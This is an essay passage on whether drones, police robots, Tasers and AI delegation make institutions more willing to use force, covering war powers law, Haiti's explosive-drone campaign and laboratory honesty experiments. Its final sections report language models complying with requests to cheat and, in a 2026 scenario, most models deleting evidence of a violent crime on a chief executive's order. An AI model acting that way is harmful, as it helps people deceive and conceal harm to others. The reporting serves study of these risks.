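American strikes outside declared war zones increased after the United States armed its drones. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism, a British news organisation, counted 57 strikes in Pakistan, Yemen and Somalia under President George W. Bush and 563, mostly by drones, under President Obama. But in Pakistan, where most of the strikes took place, the annual number peaked at 128 in 2010 and fell to three in 2016. The United States still had armed drones in 2016, so having them was not enough to keep the number of strikes high.

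Intense bombing does not require drones. Israel relied mainly on crewed aircraft when it struck more than 400 targets a day in Gaza in 2023. Drones seem more likely to make a difference in small, long campaigns, where the goal is not important enough to justify risking many soldiers. The political scientists Daniel Brunstetter and Megan Braun similarly expect drones to make small wars easier and major wars less likely.

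Counting how many of the 563 strikes added to the use of force, rather than replacing other uses of it, requires knowing what Obama would have ordered without drones. He might have used cruise missiles or special forces, paid local militias to fight, or done nothing. The answer also determines whether drones saved lives. Walsh and Schulzke cite critics who blame drones for as many as 800 civilian casualties in Pakistan, Yemen and Somalia, and an American military estimate that about 66,000 civilians died in Iraq between 2004 and 2009. The second figure includes people killed by insurgents, so it is a poor measure of the civilian deaths American ground troops cause. Still, the drone campaigns probably reduced civilian deaths if they replaced even one small ground war, whereas all the civilian casualties were additional if the campaigns replaced nothing.

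The United States had armed drones by 2001, Israel by 2004 and Britain by 2008. According to figures cited by Alparone and colleagues, another fifteen countries had acquired them by 2016, and more than half of those fifteen had used them in strikes. Use has since spread beyond armies to Haiti's police, who have attacked gangs with explosive drones. This record does not by itself show that drones make countries more willing to use force, because countries often buy them when they are already fighting or expect to fight soon, just as cities buy speed cameras because drivers are already speeding. Turkey, for instance, used drones in a Libyan civil war that was already under way. A fairer test would compare countries that obtained drones with similar countries that tried to buy them and were refused by exporters.

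Strike totals alone also cannot show whether commanders began to act on weaker evidence. Outsiders would need to know what evidence commanders had before each strike, and the United States kept most of it secret.

The critics' fourth step may hold even if voters like drones no better than troops. Singer argues that a leader who risks no soldiers doesn't need to build a consensus before using force. Ordering a strike is politically easier for a president who doesn't first have to persuade legislators, allies and the public. The American strikes on alleged drug boats since September 2025 suggest that a president can also skip asking Congress for permission.

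## War powers laws that count only danger to one's own troops

Drones can change whether the law limits an attack, even if they barely change how voters feel about it. The main American law, the War Powers Resolution of 1973, applies when a president sends forces into "hostilities". The Obama and Trump administrations both argued that an operation may not count as hostilities if it puts few or no Americans in danger. If they are right, a president can continue a campaign of drone strikes indefinitely without asking Congress.

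### The 48-hour report and the 60-day limit

Congress passed the law over President Nixon's veto near the end of the Vietnam War. Brian Finucane, a former State Department lawyer, explains the procedure in Just Security's *Dissecting the Trump Administration's Effort to Circumvent the War Powers Resolution*:

1. A president who sends forces into hostilities without authorisation, or into a situation where hostilities are imminent, must report this to Congress within 48 hours.
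2. The report starts a 60-day clock.
3. When the 60 days run out, the president must end the operation unless Congress has declared war or specifically authorised the use of force.

The president can take another 30 days if the troops need them to withdraw safely, according to BusinessWorld (2026).

The law also let Congress order forces home by a vote of both chambers, without the president's signature. A 1983 Supreme Court ruling cast doubt on that power, so Congress created a fast track for resolutions that the president can veto. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each chamber, so a president who ignores the 60-day limit needs the support of only a little over a third of one chamber.

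### "War" and "hostilities" are separate tests

The Constitution gives Congress the power to declare war, but executive branch lawyers have long held that a president can order smaller operations alone. The Justice Department's *Authority to Use Military Force in Libya* (2011) concluded that President Obama could bomb Libya without prior approval from Congress because the operation would be limited in its nature, scope and duration. The department noted that he would send no ground troops, except perhaps for rescues, and that the risk of substantial American casualties was low. Under its test, a war is usually a long and substantial engagement that exposes American personnel to significant risk.

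| | "War" | "Hostilities" |
|---|---|---|
| Where the word appears | The Constitution | The War Powers Resolution |
| What follows if it applies | The president needs approval before starting | The president must report within 48 hours and stop after 60 days without approval |
| Executive's view of Libya, 2011 | Not war | Not hostilities |
| Executive's view of the boat strikes, 2025 | No declaration of war needed | Not hostilities |

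An operation can be too small to count as war but still count as hostilities. The president may then start it alone but has 60 days to finish it. The Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, which advises the executive on the law, took roughly this view of Libya. It wrote the opinion that the bombing was not war, but disagreed when the White House later decided that the bombing was not hostilities either.

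Press accounts often blur these rules. A CNN story carried by KVIA, a Texas television station, put both claims about the boat strikes into one sentence, as if they were a single argument. Fouda (2025) wrote in *Trump administration says War Powers Resolution does not apply to boat strikes* that a president must obtain approval within 48 hours, but that is the deadline for reporting to Congress.

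### The argument over Libya

Obama reported the first strikes on 21 March 2011, so the 60 days ended on 20 May, with American forces still taking part. In June the State Department's legal adviser, Harold Koh, defended this before the Senate Foreign Relations Committee. Koh (2011), in *Libya and War Powers*, argued that four features of the operation together kept it below the level of hostilities:

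- American forces were supporting a NATO mission that the United Nations Security Council had authorised.
- They had suffered no casualties, faced no threat of significant casualties and were not exchanging fire with the enemy.
- The conflict was unlikely to escalate, partly because there were no American ground troops.
- The United States was using limited means, mainly strikes on air defences and Predator drone strikes on particular targets.

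For the second point, Koh relied on a 1975 letter to Congress in which government lawyers defined hostilities as active exchanges of fire between American and enemy units. The lawyers also suggested that the word need not cover cases where American forces were in little danger. But Koh's example, from a 1980 Justice Department opinion that reaffirmed the letter, was of sporadic attacks on American forces stationed abroad. It is quite a stretch to extend that example to cases where Americans bomb people who cannot shoot back.

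Koh also pointed out that earlier administrations had not applied the 60-day rule to serious fighting in Lebanon and Grenada in 1983 or Somalia in 1993. This helped his case, but it also means the limit was already weak even when American troops were plainly in danger.

Some leading members of Congress agreed with him at first. John Kerry, who chaired the committee, had said a few days earlier that "No American is being shot at." But the committee then approved, with support from both parties, a text stating that the operations in Libya, including the drone strikes, were hostilities.

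### The boat strikes

On 2 September 2025 the United States began bombing boats in the Caribbean, and later the eastern Pacific, that it accused of smuggling drugs. President Trump reported the first strike to Congress two days later, which made 3 November the deadline. That day a senior official said the law "has been understood to apply to placing U.S. servicemembers in harm's way", according to Roll Call's *WH: Venezuela strikes fall short of triggering legal limits*. The official said the strikes came largely from drones launched from naval vessels too far away for the boats' crews to endanger Americans.

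This went further than Koh had. The boat strikes had no United Nations mandate, and the United States was leading the campaign rather than supporting allies. Of Koh's four points, the official publicly relied almost entirely on one, the safety of American forces. The Office of Legal Counsel's opinion on the strikes may contain more arguments, but the government has kept it secret. In September 2026 a federal judge ordered the government to give him the opinion so that he could decide whether to release it, according to the ACLU's *Court Rejects Bulk of Trump Administration's Rationale for Keeping Boat Strikes Memo* (2026).

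By 2 November 2025 the military had carried out 15 strikes and killed 65 people. CBS News' *U.S. military destroys alleged drug boat in Caribbean Sea, killing 2 people* (2026) put the death toll at 248 or more after a strike on 5 December 2026. The news agency UPI, whose death toll is slightly higher, counted that as the 74th strike, according to Inquisitr's *US military kills 6 in Caribbean strike on alleged drug-trafficking boat* (2026). So about 80% of the strikes and nearly three-quarters of the deaths came after the law, as critics read it, required the campaign to end.

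The campaign has slowed since the deadline passed, from one boat strike about every four days to an average of about one a week. The legal argument seems to have let the president continue the campaign rather than intensify it, which fits the suspicion that drones do more to prolong the use of force than to start it.

Outsiders can't tell how strong the evidence against each boat was. After the strike on 30 November 2026, the military cited "confirmed intelligence" but did not name the six dead or say what drugs they were suspected of carrying. Relatives of some of the people killed in the campaign say they were fishermen. Ecuadorian fishermen who survived one attack have sued. The families of two Trinidadians have also sued, and say the two were coming home from farm work. The Coast Guard usually stops a boat, searches it and arrests the crew, so any method the strikes replaced was probably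 much milder. Ben Saul, the UN special rapporteur on counter-terrorism and human rights, found reasonable grounds to believe that the strikes amount to murder as a crime against humanity.

### The case for a broader reading

Finucane's reply begins with how Congress wrote the law. A House committee reported in 1973 that the drafters had replaced "armed conflict" with "hostilities" because it was somewhat broader, and that "hostilities" included confrontations in which nobody had yet fired. Yet the Trump administration says that the United States is in an armed conflict with drug cartels but not in hostilities with them. The Federation of American Scientists (FAS) noted that the Obama administration had made the same two claims about Libya. If the committee's report is a good guide, the claims contradict each other, because every armed conflict counts as hostilities.

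Finucane also finds it hard to believe that Congress meant to leave out airstrikes, because Nixon's bombing of Cambodia helped the law pass. Presidents of both parties have reported strikes as hostilities when Americans were in little danger. Clinton did so after firing cruise missiles at Afghanistan and Sudan in 1998, Obama after hitting Houthi radar sites in 2016, and Trump after striking Syria in 2017 and 2018. In his report on the first boat strike, Trump again seems to concede that such strikes count as hostilities.

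FCNL, a Quaker lobbying group, also cites two resolutions that Congress passed later. One, in 2019, counted refuelling other countries' aircraft in Yemen's war as hostilities, and the other, in 2020, counted the drone strike that killed the Iranian general Qasem Soleimani. Trump vetoed both, so neither became law, but they are good evidence of what a majority in Congress thought "hostilities" meant.

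The presidents' reports are weaker evidence than they seem. The strikes on Finucane's list ended long before the 60-day limit, so reporting them barely constrained the president. But the word "hostilities" triggers both the report and the limit, and it is hard to see how a strike could be hostilities for one and not the other.

Koh had answered the point about the House report in 2011. He said that the committee never made clear what either term meant, and that Jacob Javits, one of the law's main sponsors, had admitted that "hostilities" was vague and that the president would have to decide. Congress probably meant to cover airstrikes, as Finucane argues, but Koh is right that it left the word undefined. No court had defined it either, so a president's own reading tends to prevail unless Congress can stop him.

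### The votes in Congress

Congress has not stopped the boat strikes. The Senate rejected a resolution against them by 51 votes to 48 in October 2025, according to CBS News' *Senate votes down war powers resolution aimed at blocking Trump's strikes*. It rejected another by 51 to 49 in November, according to the Rapid City Post's *US Senate fails to pass war powers resolution blocking Trump attacks* (2025). Rand Paul and Lisa Murkowski were the only Republicans to vote in favor both times.

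The narrow reading could also weaken such resolutions when they pass. The fast track applies to resolutions that remove forces from "hostilities", so Finucane expects presidents to argue that such a resolution does not cover strikes from a safe distance.

Presidents can also get around the law without drones. FCNL says presidents have treated repeated attacks on the same enemy as separate events, each with its own 60-day limit. A short operation can also end before Congress votes. After American forces seized Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, in January 2026, the Senate majority leader opposed a resolution partly because the military was no longer operating there, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported.

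### The war with Iran

The bombing of Iran that began on 28 February 2026 is a useful comparison because it also lacked authorisation from Congress (Ruhl, 2026, *Reasserting Congressional War Powers*) but did not depend on drones. It clearly put Americans in danger. By May the war had killed 13 American service members and injured 404, according to Now Georgia's *US Senate again rejects resolution to force authorization for Iran war*. In a mid-May poll reported by The Philadelphia Inquirer, 64% of registered voters thought going to war had been the wrong decision.

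The administration could hardly say that its troops were not in danger, so when the deadline arrived on 1 May, Trump instead declared that a ceasefire in April had "terminated" the hostilities. The navy was still blockading Iran, and the two sides still exchanged fire at times.

In June both chambers voted to remove American forces from the Iran war, the Senate by 50 to 48, according to Michigan Public's *In symbolic vote, Congress directs Trump to remove forces from Iran war* (2026). Unlike the Yemen and Iran resolutions that Trump had vetoed, this one did not go to the president for signature. Al-Monitor (2026) reported that it was the first resolution of its kind to pass both chambers, and that the White House said it had no legal force. The White House also called the War Powers Resolution unconstitutional, whereas Koh had accepted in 2011 that Congress could impose a 60-day limit, according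 to Lawfare. In September the Senate rejected another Iran resolution by 50 to 49, according to The National's *US Senate rejects Democratic-led resolution to curb Trump's Iran war powers* (2026).

So a president with enough political will can start a war without Congress and get past the 60-day limit even while Americans are dying. That makes it doubtful that a lack of drones would have made Trump stop bombing boats in November 2025. He could have used crewed jets and made much the same argument, since a smuggler in a speedboat can't shoot down a jet at high altitude either.

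American deaths may still have made some difference in Congress. Four Republican senators voted for the June resolution on Iran, while two voted for the resolutions on the boats. But the Iran war was also far larger and more expensive, and a White House official said the resolution passed only because two Republicans were absent.

The clearest difference between the two arguments is that Trump needed at least a ceasefire, even a badly kept one, to claim that hostilities with Iran had ended, but he could make the argument about the boats without stopping anything. That argument applies as well on the 400th day as on the 61st, provided the people under attack still can't reach any Americans.

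In the decision rule, withdrawing people from danger reduces r, the danger to the institution's own side. The War Powers Resolution was supposed to add to a, the political and legal burden of using force, regardless of r. But if the law applies only when Americans are at risk, that part of a disappears along with r. The same can happen to any legal check that depends on danger to the institution's own people. Suppose a police force requires a commander's approval only for raids likely to endanger officers. If it sends in a robot instead, the raid no longer needs approval, although the people inside the house are in as much danger as before.

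## Police robots, Tasers and armed police drones

The robot in that raid is imaginary, but American police have used real ones to force an armed man out of a motel room with gas, to disarm a hostage-taker and, in one case, to kill someone. A robot keeps officers out of danger, and writers on policing have drawn opposite conclusions from that.

Welinder, in *Police Robots Could Reduce the Use of Deadly Force*, expects officers to kill less often if they use robots. American police may use deadly force to protect the public or when they face an immediate threat of death or serious harm. If a robot confronts the suspect, the threat to officers is less immediate and they have time to try something milder. Her example is a 2014 siege at an Albuquerque motel, where a man had barricaded himself in with a gun. Police sent in a robot that released chemical munitions, and he surrendered.

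Heather Roff, writing on the international relations blog Duck of Minerva, expects officers with robots to use more force. A person still operates the robot, usually under stress, and she thinks distance weakens the inhibition against violence. She cites experiments by the psychologist Joshua Greene, who asked people whether they would kill one person to save five from a runaway trolley. Only 31% said they would push a man off a footbridge by hand, but 63% said they would use a switch to drop him from a distance.

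Greene's figures support Roff less well than they seem to. When people could use a nearby switch, 59% agreed, so nearly all of the difference comes from not having to push the man rather than from distance. An officer with a gun doesn't have to push anyone either. A reader of Roff's post also objected that nobody in a trolley problem is in danger of being shot. Taking the officer away from the scene removes the pressure to shoot first.

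The American Civil Liberties Union worries, more simply, that police will use force more often once it is safe and easy for them. In the decision rule, this is a fall in r, while Roff's argument is about q, the reluctance of whoever has to carry out the act. Welinder's argument is about B, because much of the benefit of shooting an armed man is that he can no longer shoot an officer, and that benefit shrinks if no officer is near him. A robot lowers both sides of the inequality, so the rule alone can't settle the dispute.

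There seems to be no controlled study of armed police robots, and police have used the robots so rarely that such a study would be hard to run. The closest substitute is a natural experiment with the Taser, a much simpler device.

### Tasers in Chicago

A Taser fires two darts on wires up to 30 feet long and disables its target with an electric current. An officer can use it to stop someone without wrestling them to the ground. Chicago's police first bought Tasers in 2004 but gave them only to sergeants and field training officers. In March 2010 the department issued about 400 more to patrol officers, aiming to put one in every car.

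Ba and Grogger (2018), in *The Introduction of Tasers and Police Use of Force*, compared patrol officers with the sergeants and training officers, who had Tasers throughout. (The table calls the second group "sergeants", and covers incidents that they handled without patrol officers.)

| Monthly incidents per 100 officers | 2005 to February 2010 | March 2010 to August 2012 | September 2012 to 2015 |
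|---|---|---|---|
| Patrol officers, Tasers | 0.02 | 0.55 | 0.26 |
| Patrol officers, guns | 0.05 | 0.07 | 0.05 |
| Patrol officers, all force | 2.59 | 3.12 | 2.63 |
| Sergeants, all force | 1.62 | 1.87 | 2.03 |

In the first two and a half years, patrol officers' use of force rose by 0.53 incidents a month per 100 officers, and sergeants' rose by 0.25. The difference of 0.28 is about 10% of the level before 2010 and is only borderline statistically significant. Ba and Grogger estimate that Taser incidents rose by 0.52. Roughly half of the added Taser use therefore increased the total use of force, and the rest replaced other kinds, mostly milder or comparable ones such as painful holds and pepper spray. Harsher kinds did not fall significantly.

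In late 2012 the department bought a new Taser model and made every officer requalify. By then the manufacturer had added material on health risks and on officers' personal liability for excessive force. Patrol officers' Taser use halved, and Tasers began to replace harsher force, such as punches and baton blows, as well as milder force. Ba and Grogger estimate that patrol officers then used force about 14% less than they would have without Tasers.

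That last estimate is less reliable than it sounds. Patrol officers used force about as often after 2012 as they had before 2010, and the estimated reduction appears only because sergeants were using force more. The estimate also implies that about 0.5 extra Taser incidents replaced nearly 0.9 other incidents, which is more than direct substitution can explain. Perhaps people surrendered at the sight of a Taser, or patrol officers would never have followed the sergeants' trend. The fall in Taser use is easier to believe, and the retraining is a likely cause, since it told officers what consequences they could face for a careless shot. But everyone got the new weapon and the new training at the same time, so nobody can separate their effects.

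Officers clearly benefited. They were injured in 32% of incidents before the change and 25% afterwards. The rate for civilians stayed at about 25%.

Police chiefs often buy Tasers hoping to reduce shootings, but Chicago's data contain no significant evidence that they do. In an earlier training exercise, 17 of 32 officers without Tasers used their guns when facing a potentially lethal attack, compared with 7 of 32 who had Tasers. But Chicago's rules allow officers to use a Taser on anyone who actively resists, and a gun only on someone likely to cause death or serious injury, so most encounters in which an officer can use a Taser would not have ended in a shooting anyway.

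The study is a fair guide to robots in that Tasers and robots both let officers use force with less risk of getting hurt. Chicago police used Tasers heavily as soon as they got them, until the department retrained its officers. The comparison is looser in other respects. An officer with a Taser is still within 30 feet of the suspect, so r falls less than it would with a robot. The Taser is also in the car whenever a scuffle starts, whereas someone has to send for a robot and a trained operator. That probably keeps robots out of ordinary arrests for now, so the Taser results may overstate how much robots would expand the use of force. A small drone in every patrol car would be much more comparable to the Taser.

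Tasers and robots differ most in what they can do to people. A Taser rarely kills, though more than 200 people have died after a shock from one. A robot can carry anything from pepper spray to a bomb, and the Chicago results provide almost no evidence about a new weapon designed to kill.

### American robots, armed and unarmed

In 2016 police in Dallas attached explosives to a bomb-disposal robot and killed Micah Johnson, an active shooter, after negotiations broke down. Roff herself accepts that the killing was justified. The police were already trying to stop Johnson, so the robot didn't lead them to target someone they would otherwise have left alone. Without it, they would have either sent officers in, which might have killed him and some of them, or continued the siege, which might have ended in his arrest.

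Robots can also help police end sieges with less force. In the same year, the Los Angeles County Sheriff's Department used a robot to disarm a barricaded hostage-taker, according to Isaacs, Friedman and Heydari in *Regulating Police Robots*. A robot that can deliver a bomb can usually deliver tear gas too. Which one it delivers depends on what the police load onto it, and in Dallas they loaded a bomb they had improvised.

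Since then, public anger has done more than technical difficulty to keep American police robots unarmed, even though robots reduce the danger to officers. In 2022 San Francisco voted to let its police use lethal robots, then reversed the decision after a backlash. Oakland's police had sought similar permission and backed down. Axon, which makes the Taser, announced a Taser-carrying drone that year as an answer to mass shootings, then paused the project. As Isaacs and colleagues point out, the company has not given up the idea, and it later bought a business whose drones can fire five blasts of sound, each louder than a handgun.

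The New York Police Department's *Remote Controlled Robots* (2026), a policy dated 4 February, restricts the use of three models of ground robot, including the four-legged "Digidog". None carries weapons. Officers may not use them for routine patrol, traffic enforcement, crowd control or immobilising a suspect, and a supervisor from a specialist unit decides whether a robot is appropriate. That check applies however safe the officers are, so the policy avoids the gap in the war powers law. But the department can rewrite the policy itself, and the policy doesn't cover drones.

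Armed drones may be easier to introduce. New Orleans drafted a policy on them in 2026, and schools in Florida and Georgia have piloted drones that fire pepper balls. Using a pepper-ball drone against a gunman whom officers would otherwise shoot is close to what Welinder had in mind. Using one against a pupil who refuses to leave a classroom would be more like Chicago's use of Tasers in 2010.

Unarmed drones are already common. Since 2018 the police in Chula Vista, California, have launched them from the roof of their headquarters to answer emergency calls. The drone sends live video to a control room and to officers' phones, and by 2023 the programme had responded to more than 16,000 calls. If the video shows that nothing is wrong, the department can close the call without sending anyone, which spares people an encounter with an armed officer. An officer who does go is also less likely to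 be surprised. Both would be benefits, but no one can tell from that total how many calls ended without a visit, or how many flights led to an arrest that would not otherwise have happened.

Elsewhere, police have used robots to enforce rules against minor offences. Singapore has tested them for detecting smoking in prohibited areas, and Tunisia used them to enforce a pandemic curfew. These robots work like the traffic cameras described earlier, except that they can move around to detect violations.

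### Explosive drones in Haiti

Haiti has gone much further than any American police force in using armed drones. Gangs control about 90% of the capital, Port-au-Prince, according to The Republic. In 2025 the government created a task force that operates outside the normal oversight of the National Police. bne IntelliNews' *Haiti security forces killed over 1,200 people with drones in ten months* reports that it includes contractors from Vectus Global, former US Navy SEAL Erik Prince's company, which sent nearly 200 people. The task force's pilots wear goggles that show the view from a small drone packed with explosives, and they steer it until it blows up.

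Human Rights Watch (2026) counted 141 drone operations in Haiti between 1 March 2025 and 21 January 2026, based on attacks reported by organisations working there. The operations killed at least 1,243 people and injured 738, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Civilians killed by Haiti gov’t drone strikes*. That is about nine deaths per operation. Similar drones in Ukraine usually kill one person. Il Post's *Come funziona la campagna con i droni esplosivi contro le gang* (2026) notes that they often explode over empty ground there, whereas Haiti's neighbourhoods are crowded. Some of the Haitian attacks also used more than one drone.

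The dead included 43 adults and 17 children who apparently had no connection to gangs. A Human Rights Watch researcher told Ross (2026, *Most Victims of Haiti’s Drone Strikes are Innocent Civilians*) that the organisation could not verify whether the other 1,183 were gang members.

#### Added deaths or replaced raids

Police also raid gang areas on the ground, so the drones might have replaced raids that would have killed just as many people. Figures from BINUH, the UN's office in Haiti, allow a rough test. BINUH's *Quarterly Report on the Human Rights Situation in Haiti* (2026) covers October to December 2025, and its next quarterly report (2026) covers January to March 2026. Both give the total killed in operations against gangs and the number killed on the ground. The difference is the number killed from the air, which for 2025 includes some people killed by gunfire from helicopters. In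 July to September 2024, before the drones arrived, police operations killed at least 669 people, according to The Independent.

| | July–September 2024 | October–December 2025 | January–March 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths in ground operations | 669 | 498 | 626 |
| Deaths from the air | None by drone | 419 | 523 |
| Total deaths | 669 | 917 | 1,149 |
| Bystanders, ground operations | About 25% of deaths | 19% of deaths and injuries | 34% of deaths and injuries |
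| Bystanders, air operations | – | 5% of deaths and injuries | 10% of deaths and injuries |

If ground operations would otherwise have kept killing 669 people a quarter, drones replaced at most 171 of those deaths in late 2025 and 43 in early 2026. The remaining drone deaths, 248 in late 2025 and 480 in early 2026, would be additional. This estimate is crude because it rests on a single earlier quarter and has no comparison group. The government was stepping up its whole campaign against the gangs, and without drones it might have ordered bloodier raids. But drones would have had to replace a great many such raids for most drone deaths to be substitutes for deaths on the ground.

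The best argument for the drones is in the bottom rows of the table. In both quarters, bystanders made up a much smaller share of the people killed or injured from the air than of those killed or injured on the ground. A pilot who can follow one man down a street probably hits fewer bystanders than a police unit in a gunfight. But the gap may be smaller than it looks, because BINUH had to decide who belonged to a gang, which Human Rights Watch could not do for 95% of the people it counted.

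#### Whether the targets became weaker

The pace of the strikes roughly doubled, from 29 operations in August to October 2025 to 57 between November and late January. The task force may have lowered its standard for choosing targets, or it may simply have had more drones and better information. Between the two quarters in the table, the share of bystanders doubled in air operations and nearly doubled in ground operations. A lower standard for air strikes could explain the first increase, but it's more likely that both kinds of operation had moved into more crowded streets. Nobody outside the task force knows what evidence it requires before a strike.

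Some strikes were reckless. Chronicle.lu's *Hundreds killed in Haiti drone strikes including 60 civilians* reports that more than half of the 17 children died in September 2025, when a drone hit a sports centre where a gang was handing out gifts. The children killed there were between three and twelve years old. The drones' operators follow suspects on live video and are in no danger, so they have the time and distance that Welinder expects to lead to restraint. But they have no milder option, because they can't use an explosive drone to fire tear gas or accept a surrender. Once they have found the target, they can only kill or fly the drone away.

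#### What officers could have done on foot

The UN human rights office says some or most of the air operations in Haiti could amount to targeted killings, according to bne IntelliNews' *Haiti violence kills over 5,500 in ten months, UN says*. Police pursuing a particular suspect are supposed to try to arrest him, and in some places they could have tried. On 21 June 2026 the Gang Suppression Force, a UN-authorised international unit, carried out its first targeted operation in Haiti's capital and arrested 14 people, according to the United Nations (2026).

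In much of the city an arrest would have been far more dangerous. Gangs have built barricades and tried to dig trenches against armoured police vehicles, and in May 2026 an ambush on a main road north of the capital killed four officers. BINUH recorded three police deaths in operations in the last quarter of 2025 and one in the following quarter. Those numbers are low for raids that killed more than 1,100 people, but the police presumably avoided the places where they expected to lose more officers. When a gang leader was deep inside such an area, the realistic alternative to using a drone was often to leave him alone. A fall in r should produce the most expansion in this situation.

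Haiti's police were also violent when they went on foot. In 2025, BINUH referred 222 alleged executions or attempted executions by officers to the police inspectorate. Officers had already detained some of the alleged victims at checkpoints. So a drone strike didn't always replace a lawful arrest, even where officers could reach the suspect.

Legal risk did little to restrain either method. By the end of March 2026, BINUH had no information that the authorities had investigated any of the deaths or injuries from police or contractor operations. Public opposition, which stopped San Francisco, is also weaker in a city where gangs burn homes and kill people in their beds.

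#### What the campaign achieved

The government can point to some results. In early 2026 gangs withdrew from several central neighbourhoods, where killings by gangs then fell sharply. A maternity ward, two health centres and a street market reopened. BINUH attributes these gains to security operations in general, so the drones deserve only part of the credit. A clergyman told Il Post that the drones had helped police capture a strategic mountain post near Kenscoff, an area where gangs killed 164 civilians in July and August 2026. He doubted that the police had enough people to hold what they had taken.

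An explosive drone can't hold ground. Pelaez-Fernandez and Morland (2026), in *Gangs tighten grip on Haiti despite more aggressive policing, UN report finds*, reported in March that gangs were still consolidating control over large areas. In July the United Nations called the gains in the capital "partial and fragile", and by then gangs had spread into the south-east.

Drone strikes have become less frequent since the gangs left the central districts that the task force had hit most often. BINUH's *Haiti* (2026) counted nine bystanders killed or injured by drones between April and June, down from 69 in the previous quarter. But more forces now have explosive drones. Salvadoran troops who arrived in late October brought their own, and three soldiers died when they mishandled one. The Gang Suppression Force says it flies drones only for reconnaissance.

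## Laboratory evidence on handing harmful acts to machines

The commanders of Haiti's explosive drones still need a pilot for each attack, and a pilot can refuse. If software flew the drones, nobody could refuse, and a commander might order attacks that he would be ashamed to ask of a person. He might also find it easier to blame the machine if the wrong people died. In the decision rule, removing the person who could refuse would lower q, people's reluctance to act, and making blame easier to shift would lower a, the political and legal damage. Police and military records rarely show these effects, because a refused order leaves no strike or arrest to count. Laboratory experiments can test each effect separately, though usually with only a few cents or euros at stake.

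### Cheating at dice

Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025), in *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, ran 13 experiments, most using a die-roll test of honesty. Participants saw ten rolls of a die on a screen, reported each one and earned a cent for every point they reported. The rolls added up to 35, so an honest participant earned 35 cents and one who reported ten sixes earned 60. The stakes are tiny, but earlier research has found that cheating in this task predicts fare-dodging, misconduct at school and deceptive selling.

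In the first experiment, 597 people either reported the rolls themselves or had a simple program do it. Those who used the program instructed it in one of three ways:

- They wrote rules stating what to report for each of the six possible rolls.
- They chose its training data from three sets of past reports, which were honest, sometimes inflated or all sixes.
- They set its goal on a dial with seven positions, from "maximize accuracy" to "maximize profit".

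| Who or what reported the rolls | Honest participants |
|---|---|
| The participant | 95% |
| A program following the participant's rules | About 75% |
| A program trained on data the participant chose | About 50% |
| A program given a goal | About 15% |

A second experiment, with 801 people, made delegation optional. About half of those offered a program used it, and they were about as dishonest as the people in the first experiment who had to use one.

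Köbis and colleagues think that people often stay honest to avoid seeing themselves as cheats. Someone who turns a dial towards profit can leave the program to work out how to cheat, without having to write a rule that a roll of one should be reported as a six.

The 15% figure somewhat exaggerates the effect. Only one of the seven dial positions counted as honest, so people turning the dial at random would have landed on it 14% of the time. But of the people who chose a dishonest setting, between a third and a half chose maximum profit, compared with the sixth expected by chance. The results also held when the researchers measured how much people inflated their reports, so most of the effect is probably real.

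However, the effect may not be specific to machines. Neither experiment let people give the same vague goal to another person. A manager who tells a salesman to hit his target and doesn't ask how may get much the same cover.

### Asking a person and asking a chatbot

Köbis and colleagues had 390 people write instructions in plain language, once for a human agent and once for a chatbot. About a quarter of the instructions asked for some cheating, close to the rate among people who wrote rules. People did not request significantly more cheating from the chatbot than from the human.

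A later experiment used tax reporting instead of dice. Participants earned money by sorting numbers and then had to declare their income, and 35% of the declared amount went to the Red Cross. On average, they wanted a human agent to declare 85.0% of their income and a machine to declare 82.9%. The difference was statistically significant but small, though two percentage points would matter to a tax office.

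People seem to ask for worse behaviour mainly because they can avoid describing it, and much less because a machine will carry it out. More worryingly, when people could choose an agent by its past reports, they preferred dishonest agents, whether human or machine, but were more likely to pick a fully dishonest machine than a fully dishonest person. An institution that buys software because it produced the most fines elsewhere would be making a similar choice.

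### How often people and machines obeyed

Another 975 people then acted as the agents. They could earn up to 50 cents by reporting what the principal wanted, so refusing cost them money. The Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behavior* reports that when the principal wanted maximum cheating, 42% of the human agents complied, compared with 93% for GPT-4. GPT-4 also obeyed instructions written for people, and many people refused instructions written for machines, so differences in wording don't explain the gap. In a further test, Llama 3.3 obeyed 79% of such requests, while GPT-4, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet each obeyed 98%.

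The tax experiment gives a more detailed picture of how people resist:

| Response when the principal wanted to declare nothing | People | Machines |
|---|---|---|
| Declared all the income | 35% | 35% |
| Declared part of it | 39% | 4% |
| Declared none of it | 26% | 61% |

The machines were as likely as people to be completely honest. They obeyed more often overall because people who were willing to cheat usually cheated only partially. Human enforcers also carry out orders leniently without openly refusing them, as when a traffic officer writes a warning instead of a fine. An institution that replaces them with machines may lose more of this quiet leniency than outright refusals.

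### Telling the models not to cheat

Köbis and colleagues also tried adding a warning to the instructions. The mildest version was a reminder that dishonesty violates fairness, a second described misreporting the dice as dishonest, and the strongest read, "You are not permitted to misreport die-roll outcomes under any circumstances." They put the warning either in the system prompt, which holds a developer's standing instructions to the model, or at the end of the user's message.

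GPT-4, the oldest model, became mostly honest with any of the warnings in either position. The other three still usually cheated unless the outright ban came at the end of the user's message. In the tax experiment, the ban again worked best at the end of the user's message, but milder warnings in that position also made every model except Llama mostly honest.

Someone who wants to cheat won't add a ban to their own request. A developer could add it automatically, as the researchers did, but would have to foresee each kind of wrongdoing. If an institution runs its own model, the people who would have to write the ban may be the ones who want the act carried out.

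### Models from 2026

These models date from 2023 and 2024, and nobody seems to have repeated the dice experiment with current ones. The closest newer test involves a much more serious order. In *I must delete the evidence*, Rivasseau (2026) told 16 models that they were monitoring employees' messages for a fictional bank and should obey its chief executive. The messages showed that an employee had found evidence of fraud, gone to confront the chief executive and ended up bleeding in the basement. The chief executive then told the model to delete the employee's messages.

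Each of the 16 models went through the scenario ten times in January 2026. The models deleted evidence in 105 of the 160 runs, and twelve of them did so at least half the time. The other four, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude Sonnet 4, o3 and GPT-5.2, never did, and GPT-5.2 tried to get help for the employee every time. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had obeyed nearly every request to cheat at dice, so a model's obedience when a few cents are at stake does not reliably predict whether it will help cover up a violent crime.

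Rivasseau's instructions strongly pushed the models to obey by telling them to protect the bank's profits and delete messages that could create liability. No people took the same test, so it can't show whether people would have refused more often. But the models varied widely in how often they refused, so an institution refused by one model could switch to another.

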